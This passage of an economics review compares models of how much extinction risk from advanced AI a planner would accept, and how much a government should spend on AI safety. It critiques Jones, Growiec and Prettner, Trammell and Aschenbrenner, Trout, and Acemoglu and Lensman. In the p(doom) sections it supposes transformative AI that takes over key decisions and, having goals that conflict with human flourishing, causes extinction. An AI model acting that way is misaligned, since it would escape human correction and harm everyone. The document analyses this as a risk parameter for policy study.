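Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year. With AI, it either grows at 10 percent or becomes infinite immediately, which economists call a singularity. With a life-year worth 6 years of consumption, as before, the calculation fits on one page:

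| | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility ceiling, ū | 7 | 6.5 |
| Value of living at the ceiling, ū/r | 350 | 325 |
| Shortfall with 2% growth | 25 | 8.33 |
| Shortfall with 10% growth | 8.33 | 2.27 |
| Cutoff for 10% growth | 16.67/341.67 = 4.9% | 6.06/322.73 = 1.9% |
| Cutoff for infinite growth | 25/350 = 1/14 = 7.1% | 8.33/325 = 1/39 = 2.6% |

For infinite growth, Jones also gives a closed form:

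δ* = 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r],

where v is the value of a life-year today and g₀ is growth without AI. The first factor is the share of the ceiling that people are still missing. With γ = 2 the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum, so this is 1/7. The second factor is the share of the shortfall that ordinary growth would leave in place, which is a half. Infinite wealth is therefore worth a risk of only 1 in 14.

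In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity". This is roughly right when γ = 2, since 10 percent growth then removes two-thirds of the shortfall from the utility ceiling. It is wrong for log utility, which Jones approximates with γ = 1.01. That value puts the ceiling at 106, while people today are at 6. The cutoff, meaning the highest extinction risk worth taking, is then 35 percent for 10 percent growth and 93 percent for infinite growth. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling and the cutoff for infinite growth is 100 percent.

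### Why longer life matters more than wealth

Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This lowers r from 2 to 1.5 percent, because fewer deaths mean faster population growth. If γ is 2, the first term in the formula, which wealth couldn't change, rises from 350 to 467.

| γ | 10% growth only | Longer lives only | Both |
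|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

The first and last columns are Jones's results, and the middle one comes from the same formula with growth left at 2 percent. Nearly all of the increase comes from longer lives. Jones explains that mortality gains are "in the same units" as existential risk. Both change how many years people live, while extra wealth only makes each year better, up to the ceiling.

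Houlden notes that the cutoff approaches 25 percent when γ is high. Someone who discounts the future at 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of dying can expect 50 discounted years of life. Halving the chance of death raises this to 66.7 years. A 25 percent risk of extinction brings it back down to 50, so this person would be indifferent to taking that risk even if it brought no gain in wealth.

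Doubling life expectancy is an extreme assumption, but smaller gains also matter. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, reducing mortality by just a tenth raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk from 4.9 to 9.7 percent.

Jones also assumes that mortality never improves without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality in 50 years, the highest extinction risk worth taking for an AI that halves mortality now falls from 29 to 20 percent.

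This formula adds up the utility of everyone alive each year, so mortality matters only through the size of the population. If people had fewer children as they lived longer and the population grew no faster than before, the total would not change, and the cutoff would return to 4.9 percent. The people alive today would still gain a third more discounted years each, so a planner who cared only about them would accept about the same risk as in the table. Houlden describes a revised version of Jones's model that solves part of this problem. It adds up utility over people's lifetimes instead of calendar years, and it separates the rate at which individuals discount their own futures from the rate at which society discounts later generations. In that version, the cutoff for doubled lifespans is again about 25 percent.

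### A more patient planner

Lower discounting has opposite effects depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones reduces r from 2 to 0.55 percent and calculates the cutoffs for infinite growth again:

| γ | Wealth only, r = 2% | Wealth only, r = 0.55% | Wealth and longer lives, baseline | Wealth and longer lives, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

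If AI brings only wealth, a patient planner is more cautious than an impatient one. Over a long future, ordinary growth takes people almost to the ceiling on welfare, so AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction would destroy that whole future.

If AI also halves mortality, r falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent. Living at the ceiling for ever is then worth eleven times as much, which justifies a risk of up to 91 percent. This cutoff depends on the population growing faster for ever. Jones replies that lower mortality raises the acceptable risk even without this, and gives an example in which a fixed number of people are born each year. With no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population once and justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, rather than 91 percent.

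### The table in *The Economics of p(doom)*

Growiec and Prettner calculate the same kind of cutoff for transformative AI (TAI), which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. In the April 2026 version, growth is 1.75 percent a year without TAI and between 5 and 40 percent with it. TAI kills everyone immediately if its goals turn out to conflict with human flourishing. These are the tolerated risks for 30 percent growth:

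| γ | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | not defined | TAI | TAI | TAI |
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

In the paper's preferred case, γ = 1.5 with 3 percent discounting, the table gives a cutoff of 0.0028, or 0.28 percent. One sentence in the results section misstates this as "0.0028%", but the later discussion gives the correct 0.28 percent. The table also seems to contain an error for γ = 1.5 with 1 percent discounting. It gives a cutoff of 0.17 percent for both 5 and 10 percent growth, but the formula gives 0.11 percent at 5 percent growth.

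Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their figures support this for log utility, but for γ = 2 the tolerated risk falls as the discount rate falls, as in Jones's model without longer lives. Log utility has no ceiling, so the benefit of faster growth keeps building up and a patient planner values it more. As the discount rate approaches zero, the tolerated risk under log utility approaches 1 − g₀/g, which is 94 percent for 30 percent growth.

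The planner also accepts more risk when the catastrophe is delayed. Suppose TAI begins with the right goals but can't correct them later, and this leads to extinction after 50 years. In the preferred case, with a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction as well, the planner accepts up to a 1.2 percent chance that TAI has this flaw. This is about four times the cutoff for immediate extinction, because at a 3 percent discount rate only 22 percent of the future's value comes after year 50.

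### Cells with no number

The cells marked "TAI" and "not defined" are corner cases that result from infinite welfare. When γ is below 1, utility has no ceiling and eventually grows at the rate (1 − γ)g. If the discount rate is no higher than this, the total grows without limit as the planner adds later years, so U is infinite.

With γ = 0.7 and 30 percent growth, (1 − γ)g is 9 percent a year, above every discount rate in the table. The world with TAI therefore has infinite welfare. Without TAI, the rate is 0.525 percent, so welfare is infinite only when the discount rate is 0.2 percent. This produces three kinds of cell:

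- "TAI", where welfare is infinite only with TAI, so the planner accepts any immediate risk short of certain extinction;
- "not defined", where welfare is infinite either way, so the planner has nothing to compare;
- "no TAI", which appears in the paper's other tables, where welfare is infinite only without TAI, because TAI eventually causes extinction.

The same planner can receive opposite advice depending on when the danger comes. With γ = 0.7 and 30 percent growth, the paper's results are:

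| Discount rate | Immediate one-off risk | Certain extinction after T years | Hazard that rises to a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | not defined | never accept | never accept |
| 1% | accept any risk below 100% | accept if T is at least 36 | accept if the maximum is below 8.5% a year |
| 5% | accept any risk below 100% | accept if T is at least 16 | accept if the maximum is below 9.2% a year |

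The cutoff for acceptable extinction risk rises smoothly with the growth rate TAI brings, and a "TAI" cell means the cutoff has reached 100 percent. At a 5 percent discount rate and γ = 0.7, the cutoff is 56 percent for 10 percent growth, 89 percent for 15 percent growth, and 100 percent for growth of about 16.7 percent or more. The recommendation to accept any risk therefore depends on a forecast that growth will stay above a certain rate forever, which nobody could check.

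A planner can resolve the "not defined" cells by adding up welfare in both worlds to the same distant date and then moving that date further away. Utility grows faster with TAI, so the risky world eventually has the higher total for any risk below 100 percent, and the "not defined" cells become "TAI". The "no TAI" cells don't change, because a world that ends has a finite total.

If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case would, on their assumptions, accept a hazard that starts below about 0.004 percent a year. They conclude that this planner should "never" develop transformative AI (TAI), but that result comes from rounding. A small enough hazard must be acceptable, because TAI with no hazard is better than no TAI.

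### Why the two papers disagree by a factor of thousands

At γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9 percent risk of extinction for 10 percent growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a corresponding risk of between 0.0002 and 0.0009 percent, depending on the discount rate. The models are almost the same, and the accepted risks again differ because the utility formulas set zero utility at different points.

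Growiec and Prettner use u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), which is zero when c is 1, the subsistence level. The paper gives no number for today's consumption, c₀, so the figure of 47,000 times subsistence has to come from its tables. With log utility, U is ln(c₀)/ρ + g/ρ². At 3 percent discounting, the growth term g/ρ² is 19.4 without TAI and 333.3 with 30 percent growth. The published cutoff of 45.4 percent then requires

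(ln(c₀)/0.03 + 19.4)/(ln(c₀)/0.03 + 333.3) = 0.546,

which gives ln(c₀) = 10.76, or c₀ of about 47,000. The same value reproduces the published cutoffs for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2. It also looks like a yearly income in dollars.

In this formula, 1 + (γ − 1)v equals c₀^(γ−1). At γ = 2 the first factor in Jones's closed form is therefore 1/7 with Jones's calibration and 1/47,000 with theirs. People in their model already have 99.998 percent of the highest possible utility, so TAI has almost nothing to offer them. Setting v to 6 in their model, and changing nothing else, gives these cutoffs for 30 percent growth and 3 percent discounting:

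| γ | Value of a life-year implied by the paper (in years of consumption) | Published cutoff | Cutoff if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 7.8% |

With v at 6, the highest extinction risk a planner with γ = 2 would accept is about 8 percent, close to Jones's results. In the version where extinction comes after 50 years, the planner with γ = 1.5 would accept a 68 percent chance of extinction instead of about 1.2 percent.

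The implied values of life don't fit how people behave. If a life-year were worth 47,000 years of consumption, the average American would pay about $1,900 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing a year of life. At Jones's value of 6, the payment would be 24 cents.

Jones's scale has the opposite problem, since at γ = 2 it implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than dying. A scale that puts zero at $800 a year, a little over $2 a day, mostly avoids this. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, it makes c₀ equal to 50, implies that a life-year is worth 49 years of consumption, and gives a cutoff of 1.1 percent. No scale with γ = 2 can fit both the value Americans place on life and the wish of very poor people to go on living, so this model can't narrow the cutoff much beyond a range of 1 to 8 percent. The published figure of 0.0012 percent is far below that range.

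### Which probability to compare with the cutoff

The choice of scale can change the recommended policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that forecasters on Metaculus, an online prediction platform, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 5 percent, with about 3 percentage points of that due to AI. In the paper's preferred case, a 3 percent risk is ten times the cutoff for adoption with the published scale, but well below the cutoff with v at 6.

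But the cutoff applies to the risk if society adopts AI, whereas public estimates usually include the chance that such AI never arrives. Growiec and Prettner calculate the probability of doom from four others. Transformative AI (TAI) arrives with probability p₁ and takes over key decisions with probability p₂. Its goals are wrong from the start with probability p₃, or they become wrong later and can't be corrected with probability p₄. If each of these is 50 percent, the overall probability of doom is about 19 percent, but it is 75 percent once TAI has taken over key decisions.

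The gap can be even wider for low estimates. Growiec and Prettner illustrate how a 0.38 percent estimate from superforecasters, a group of expert forecasters, could arise by setting p₁ at 20 percent and the other three probabilities at 10 percent. Most of the safety then comes from TAI not arriving or not taking over, and if it does take over, the chance of doom is 19 percent. A planner who compared 0.38 percent with a cutoff of 15.8 percent would adopt TAI, while one who used 19 percent would have a reason to refuse, unless enough of the danger came late.

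### Digital people

Critics object that Jones's model is fitted to present-day humans, although advanced AI might create digital people, such as copies of human minds or AI systems whose welfare matters morally. For this reason, harsimony drops Jones's assumption that AI changes the death rate but not the birth rate. The acceptable risk then rises linearly with population growth and reaches 100 percent when population growth equals the discount rate.

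A single jump in population has a similar effect. If AI adds nine digital people for every human, each as well off as a human, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 90 percent. The ceiling on each person's utility doesn't keep the cutoff low here, because the population has no limit.

One reply is to count the logarithm of the population, as harsimony does. Multiplying 8 billion people by ten raises the logarithm by only a tenth, and the cutoff is then about 14 percent. harsimony reports higher figures for a logarithmic formula, partly because of setting the starting population to 1 to simplify the mathematics. This shifts the utility function, which changes the cutoff because extinction has a fixed value of zero in this model, though harsimony says such shifts make no difference. Suppose γ is 2, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI brings infinite consumption and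 raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent. The cutoff is then 53 percent with a starting population of 1 and about 10 percent with 8 billion.

The assumption that human extinction leaves nothing of value may also be wrong if there are digital people. If AI systems replaced humanity and their lives were worth half as much in total as the human future without AI, the cutoff for 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 to 9.3 percent. Whether a government should count those lives is a moral question outside the scope of the model.

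### The far future

Another criticism is that the model gives too little weight to the far future. With r at 2 percent, only 13.5 percent of the value of a constant stream of utility comes after the first century. A lower discount rate makes the planner much more cautious if AI brings only wealth.

The size of the future multiplies welfare both with and without AI, however, so it cancels out unless AI makes the future longer or larger. Suppose the world without AI has a background extinction hazard of 0.03 percent a year from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar threats, so that humanity would last a few thousand years on average. This hazard is near the pessimistic end of what Growiec and Prettner suggest. An AI that removed it would raise the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth from 4.9 to 6.3 percent. If the planner were more patient, with r at 0.5 percent before adding the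 hazard, the cutoff would rise from 2.3 to 7.9 percent. Here too, greater patience lowers the cutoff if AI leaves the hazard in place and raises it if AI removes the hazard.

Growiec and Prettner accept that a lower background hazard would favour adopting transformative AI (TAI), but they doubt that the reduction would be large enough. They expect the danger from TAI itself to be several orders of magnitude greater than the background hazard it could remove. AI might also raise the background hazard by helping people design pathogens or making nuclear escalation easier.

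### Should utility have a ceiling?

The most basic criticism is of the ceiling on utility, because the low cutoffs follow almost directly from it. Jones defends the ceiling by citing a large economics literature that uses γ above 1 and by noting the unappealing results without it. harsimony adds that measured values of γ are around 1.5, and that even stock traders consider log utility too risky to follow.

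These arguments support a curved utility function but give little evidence of where its ceiling is. Houlden reports economist Philip Trammell's point that the ceiling may rise as people invent new products. Someone with unlimited money today can live better than someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago, because of modern medicine, food and electronics. If AI immediately raised the ceiling by 10 percent, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 to 13.7 percent. That is a bigger increase than infinite consumption would produce under the old ceiling. If ordinary progress would have raised the ceiling by the same amount 50 years later, the cutoff would be about 10 percent.

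Unequal gains would lower the cutoff. Jones assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If only half the population got 10 percent growth and the rest stayed at 2 percent, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 4.9 to 2.5 percent. If only a tenth of people benefited, it would fall to 0.5 percent, and the other nine-tenths would face the risk of extinction without benefiting.

Both papers are also limited by using a single number, γ, to determine how much people dislike gambles and how quickly they lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer over time. Someone could find a much richer future very attractive and still refuse to bet humanity's survival on it, but in these models a planner who values great wealth highly must also be willing to gamble for it. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this limitation and suggest Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, a more general kind of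 utility function that separates the two attitudes.

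## How much should a government spend on reducing the risk?

If AI is coming whatever a government does, the government still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025) uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think the Covid response was optimal.

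The value of a statistical life is a better guide. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is 5 to 6 percent of GDP a year. This is the most a government should pay to remove the whole risk, and the best amount also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

### The rule for the best share

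Suppose society has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. Everyone dies at the end of the period with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The planner maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where V is the value of people's remaining lives if they survive and β discounts it. One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c) in lost consumption and brings −δ′(x)βV in expected survival. At an interior solution the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by x/(c·u′(c)), and writing s for the share of income spent on safety, gives

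s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(c·u′(c)).

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk, and the third is the value of life, measured in years of consumption.

In a low case, Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01 and risk at 1 percent. The value of life is 180, since $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent, and s is almost the same. Because the value of life is measured in years of consumption, this is 1.8 percent of one year's GDP, or about $540 billion for the United States. Spread over a decade, it would be 0.18 percent a year.

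### Jones's estimates

For a fuller answer, Jones needs a formula for how risk responds to money. If n is total spending, measured in years' worth of GDP, the formula amounts to

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ⁿ].

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, γ is 2, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent.

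Jones finds that the best policy in the baseline is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
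| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| The planner also counts one future generation | 29.5% |

When spending is very effective, the best share is lower because less money is needed to reduce the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent and varying the other assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, dividing φ or ξ by five, or the risk by ten, is enough to make the best share zero.

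*The Economics of p(doom)* reports an even larger number. Its planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove the danger completely, even at the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates of that danger. This figure does not show whether spending could remove the danger, and the calculation uses the utility formula that puts a very high value on a year of life.

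### Ten years of spending cost ten years of consumption

Jones's spending shares are too high by the model's own figures. Lowering the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent costs a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, but is worth $25,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. A planner who compared the two would not spend the money, yet the model's baseline result is to spend 1.58 years' worth of GDP.

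The discrepancy comes from the units. The formulas base the fall in risk on ten years of spending, but they value life in years of consumption and include only one year of the programme's cost. Including all ten years divides the return on each dollar by ten.

The corrected return on the first dollar is easy to calculate. After ten years a 40-year-old has 30 years left to live, so Jones scales the value of life down to about 122 years of consumption, including discounting. The first dollar therefore buys

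φ × δ₀ × ln(1/(1 − ξ)) × 122 = 0.5 × 1% × 0.69 × 122 = 0.42,

or 42 cents' worth of safety. With a 1 percent risk, the best spending is zero. The same correction applied to the simulations makes zero the best choice in more than four-fifths of them.

The case for spending is much stronger if the risk is higher. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, found a median estimate of existential risk of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. The corrected model recommends spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. Counting one future generation makes spending worthwhile even at a 1 percent risk, though only 2.7 percent of GDP. Chevalier calls Jones's conclusion that society should invest significantly "incontrovertible", given experts' forecasts. In the corrected model, that conclusion depends on forecasts of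 several percent.

The least certain number is ξ. Gan, who studies how safety research can meet a deadline, notes that nobody has measured how much danger that research removes. A break-even calculation does not need a formula. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion a year, as easy to justify. That comes to $1 trillion over ten years. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the programme would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. Under the baseline formula, it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points. A government that could find a few unusually productive projects might do much better.

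### When the best spending is zero, moderate or the maximum

The best amount to spend is zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. It is the maximum the government allows only if the last permitted dollar still buys more than a dollar's worth. Otherwise it lies between zero and that maximum, because each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before and each additional dollar taken from consumption reduces welfare by more.

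The table shows the corrected model with Jones's other baseline assumptions. The last column removes both kinds of curvature, so every dollar removes the same amount of risk until the removable risk is gone.

| Risk with no spending | Safety bought by the first dollar | Best share of GDP | Best share with straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | $0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | $1.27 | 2.7% | 14.4% |
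| 5% | $2.12 | 8.3% | 14.4% |
| 10% | $4.23 | 15.8% | 14.4% |

Both planners start spending when the risk passes about 2.4 percent. A planner with a linear protection rule, such as Herzog's, immediately spends the most that can be useful, while one with a curved rule raises spending gradually from zero.

When the budget is capped, the best policy is again close to all or nothing. If the government can spend at most 5 percent of GDP, the planner spends nothing at risks below 2.4 percent, the maximum at risks above 3.7 percent, and part of the budget in between. If the cap is 1 percent of GDP, the planner spends part of the budget only at risks between about 2.4 and 2.6 percent. At the scale of real safety budgets, a planner who thinks the first dollar is worth spending should therefore nearly always spend the whole budget.

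The formula for s/(1 − s) doesn't show whether zero spending is optimal. Under Jones's risk function, η is zero when spending is zero, so the equation holds there whether or not zero is best. Keeping effectiveness constant at 0.01, as in the low case, rules out zero spending by assumption, because a constant percentage effect makes the first dollar infinitely productive.

### Spending that rises as society gets richer

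Jones's planner makes one decision about one period. In the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the planner adjust safety spending continuously while technology advances. If Y is the most that society could consume with its technology, and s is the share it gives up for safety, the yearly hazard is

δ = δ̄ × Yᵃ × (1 − s)ᵇ, with b > a > 0 and b > 1.

The share s covers both safety spending and consumption lost through bans on dangerous production methods. If b were not greater than a, only falling consumption could keep people safe.

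Giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard by b percent. The planner therefore spends nothing while

b × δ × V < c·u′(c),

where V is now the expected value of civilisation's whole future. This is the same test as in Jones's model, whether the first dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. Early on it fails, because people are poor enough to need the consumption and the hazard is low. As technology advances, the hazard rises, the future becomes more valuable and extra consumption matters less. At some date the test is met, and spending starts to rise from zero.

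In the simulation, a and b are 1 and 2, γ is 1.5 and technology grows 2 percent a year. Year 75 stands for the present, when the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year and the first dollar of safety spending would be worth a little under 50 cents. Safety spending starts around year 100. Far in the future, the share of output that people consume falls by about 1.2 percent a year, but consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year. The hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year, fast enough to leave a 65 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens. The best policy therefore starts with no spending on protection, and the share of output spent on it later rises toward 100 percent without reaching it.

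The long wait before any spending and the later fall in the hazard both depend on the model's formulas. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the wait is unappealing and attribute it to the limited effect of the first dollar spent. If that dollar were extremely productive, spending would start immediately. The hazard falls only if γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, people value extra consumption so much that the planner lets the hazard settle at a constant level, and extinction is eventually certain.

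Faster growth can lower the total risk in this model because the danger depends on the level of technology, and a society that grows faster spends less time at each level on its way to a safer future. Faster growth also makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner, and the prospect of a better future justifies more spending now. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology at year 75 raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology instead stopped at today's level with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, society would accumulate as much risk in 430 years as the growing society faces over its entire future.

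This argument is about speeding up all technologies together. Another example in the paper shows that speeding up dangerous AI without also speeding up safety measures could make extinction certain. The argument also weakens if each new step in technology carries a fixed risk, because faster growth then doesn't change the total risk unless it leads to more safety spending. The December 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive". Neither version argues against regulation, because the richer society eventually becomes safe through strict rules.

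### Several catastrophes at once

A government also has to consider pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that judging each programme by its own costs and benefits can give the wrong answer. In their example, two disasters will each halve consumption at a future date. The government can avert either one by giving up 35 percent of consumption, both now and at that date. Consumption today starts at 1, and welfare is −(1/c₀ + 1/c₁), the γ = 2 formula, where c₀ is consumption today and c₁ is consumption at the future date.

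| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40 percent of consumption to avert either of the two disasters, so a programme costing 35 percent passes a cost-benefit test for each one on its own. But after paying for the first programme, people are poorer and have less to lose later. They would then pay only 33 percent to avert the second disaster, which is less than the programme costs, so the best policy is to avert exactly one.

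Ranking the disasters by seriousness doesn't solve the problem. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting the first of three disasters has benefits far above its cost, while averting either of the other two has benefits only somewhat above its cost. Averting all three is better than averting only the first, but the best policy is to avert the second and third and accept the first.

The result holds only when γ is above 1 and the programmes are large. With log utility (γ = 1), averting each disaster in the two-disaster example is worth 29 percent of consumption, whether or not the government averts the other. Small programmes barely change consumption, so the ordinary test works for them.

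A planner who can divide spending between risks is also less likely to have to abandon one to address another. Suppose the planner in Jones's corrected model faced two separate 10 percent risks of extinction, each with the baseline assumptions about safety spending. Either risk alone would justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP, but a planner facing both would spend about 12 percent on each. Dropping one entirely is more likely to be right if a programme needs a large minimum budget to work.

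Martin and Pindyck model disasters that destroy consumption, and the risk of one such disaster makes averting another more valuable. In one example, the most that society would pay to avert a disaster rises from 33 to 40 percent of consumption when it also faces a second one. An extinction risk instead makes averting another extinction risk less valuable. If something else has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone in the same decade, a dollar spent on AI safety is worth a fifth less. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) extends the analysis to disasters that cause deaths.

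### Why insurance can't replace protection

Safety spending differs from ordinary insurance, though people sometimes describe it as insurance. Ordinary insurance leaves the risk unchanged and pays for losses afterwards, which moves money to the situations in which people need it most. Someone with γ = 2 and a 10 percent chance of losing half their consumption would pay up to 9.1 percent of consumption for full cover, although a fair premium is only 5 percent.

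Insurance works if other people have money left to pay the claim. If a disaster halves consumption everywhere, nobody can compensate everyone else, though governments can still shift money towards the worst-hit. After extinction, nobody is left to pay or be paid. Even if an insurer could survive, the money would be worth nothing, so the best amount of insurance against extinction is zero at any price, even though the best amount to spend on protection against the same risk can be several percent of GDP.

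Liability law has the same gap. It gives companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, but a company can't pay for a harm that kills its victims, its insurers and the courts. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging AI developers in advance instead. Developers training models above a set amount of computing power would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. The government would cover the losses from disasters that society survives. Trout acknowledges that it could pay nothing after extinction, so for that risk the fee would work purely as a tax.

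Fees encourage developers to be careful only if safer developers pay less. American nuclear operators paid indemnity fees in proportion to a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower its fee. A tax on AI chips, which Jones raises as a possibility, would have a similar weakness. Trout would set the fees from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays people more when their answers are more common than others predicted. Honest answers earn the most as long as each person expects most of the others to be honest. Developers would gain from understating the danger, so the programme could leave out a developer's own estimates when it calculates that developer's fee.

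The revenue would help pay for safety research, which benefits every developer but which none has enough reason to fund alone. Trout proposes Quadratic Financing, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If ten developers gave a project $1 million each, it would receive $100 million, with the government adding $90 million, but the government would add nothing if a single developer gave the same $10 million.

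A fee equal to the full expected harm from extinction would be $3.4 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American, at $10 million a life. A developer facing this fee and expecting a $10 billion profit from a training run would go ahead only if the risk were below about three in a million. Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept a one-off risk of up to 4.9 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth, because the planner counts the gains to everyone, while the developer counts only its own profit. Charging developers for all the expected harm without rewarding them for the benefits to others would therefore come close to a ban, even where the planner would want AI. A lower fee would still encourage developers to use safer training methods and would raise money for research.

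## Does the chance to wait and learn rule out the extremes?

So far the planner has mostly had to choose between AI and no AI on today's evidence. A government can also hold AI back for some years, learn more and then decide. If waiting brings information or better safety methods, a permanent ban is rarely the best policy, because a temporary ban gives the same protection and still allows AI to be used later. But in several of the models below, the best policy at a given moment is still all or nothing, and learning only determines when to switch.

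### Adopting AI one sector at a time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024) divides the economy into many sectors. Each can keep its old technology or switch to AI, whose output grows faster (at rate g instead of g₀). The planner believes with probability μ that AI can cause a disaster, in which case the disaster arrives at a hazard rate of δ a year. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers μ.

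When the disaster comes, each sector that uses AI suffers yearly harm worth d times its AI output, and with probability z it can't go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots even once it is clear that they harm learning. If a sector produces Q with AI and Q₀ without it, the planner should switch it to AI when

Q − Q₀ > μδz · [Q₀/(ρ − g₀) + (d − 1)Q/(ρ − g)].

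The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μδz is the chance per year that a disaster comes and the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the resulting loss, which is the old technology's output plus the harm in excess of AI's own output, summed over all later years.

Each sector's best choice is always a corner, with no AI before some date and only AI afterwards. The date depends on d, so a planner who follows this rule introduces AI gradually across the economy. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20 percent, δ is 5 percent, z is one half, ρ is 4 percent and g₀ is 2 percent. AI and the old technology start out equally productive, and d ranges evenly from 1 to 5. If AI output grows at 2.6 percent, the formula gives AI to 3 percent of sectors by year 20, 29 percent by year 30 and 78 percent by year 40. These are the dates at which particular sectors should switch:

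| Harm as a multiple of AI output, d | AI output grows 2.6% a year | AI output grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 18 | year 9 |
| 3 | year 35 | year 48 |
| 5 | year 43 | year 59 |

Faster growth leads the planner to adopt AI sooner in the safest sectors but later in the others, so the whole economy finishes adopting it 16 years later. The others are delayed because harm grows with AI's abilities. The total discounted harm from being stuck with a harmful technology is 71 times the first year's net harm at 2.6 percent growth and 500 times at 3.8 percent. Faster growth also raises the benefits, but most of them come far in the future, so a short delay loses little of them. As the growth rate g approaches the discount rate ρ, the planner adopts almost no AI.

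This result depends on harm always growing as fast as AI output. If harm grew only as fast as the old technology, AI output would eventually outgrow the harm, and faster growth would bring adoption forward. The long delays also depend on AI starting out no more productive than the old technology. If it were already twice as productive, with 2.6 percent growth, a quarter of sectors should switch at once and the rest within 23 years.

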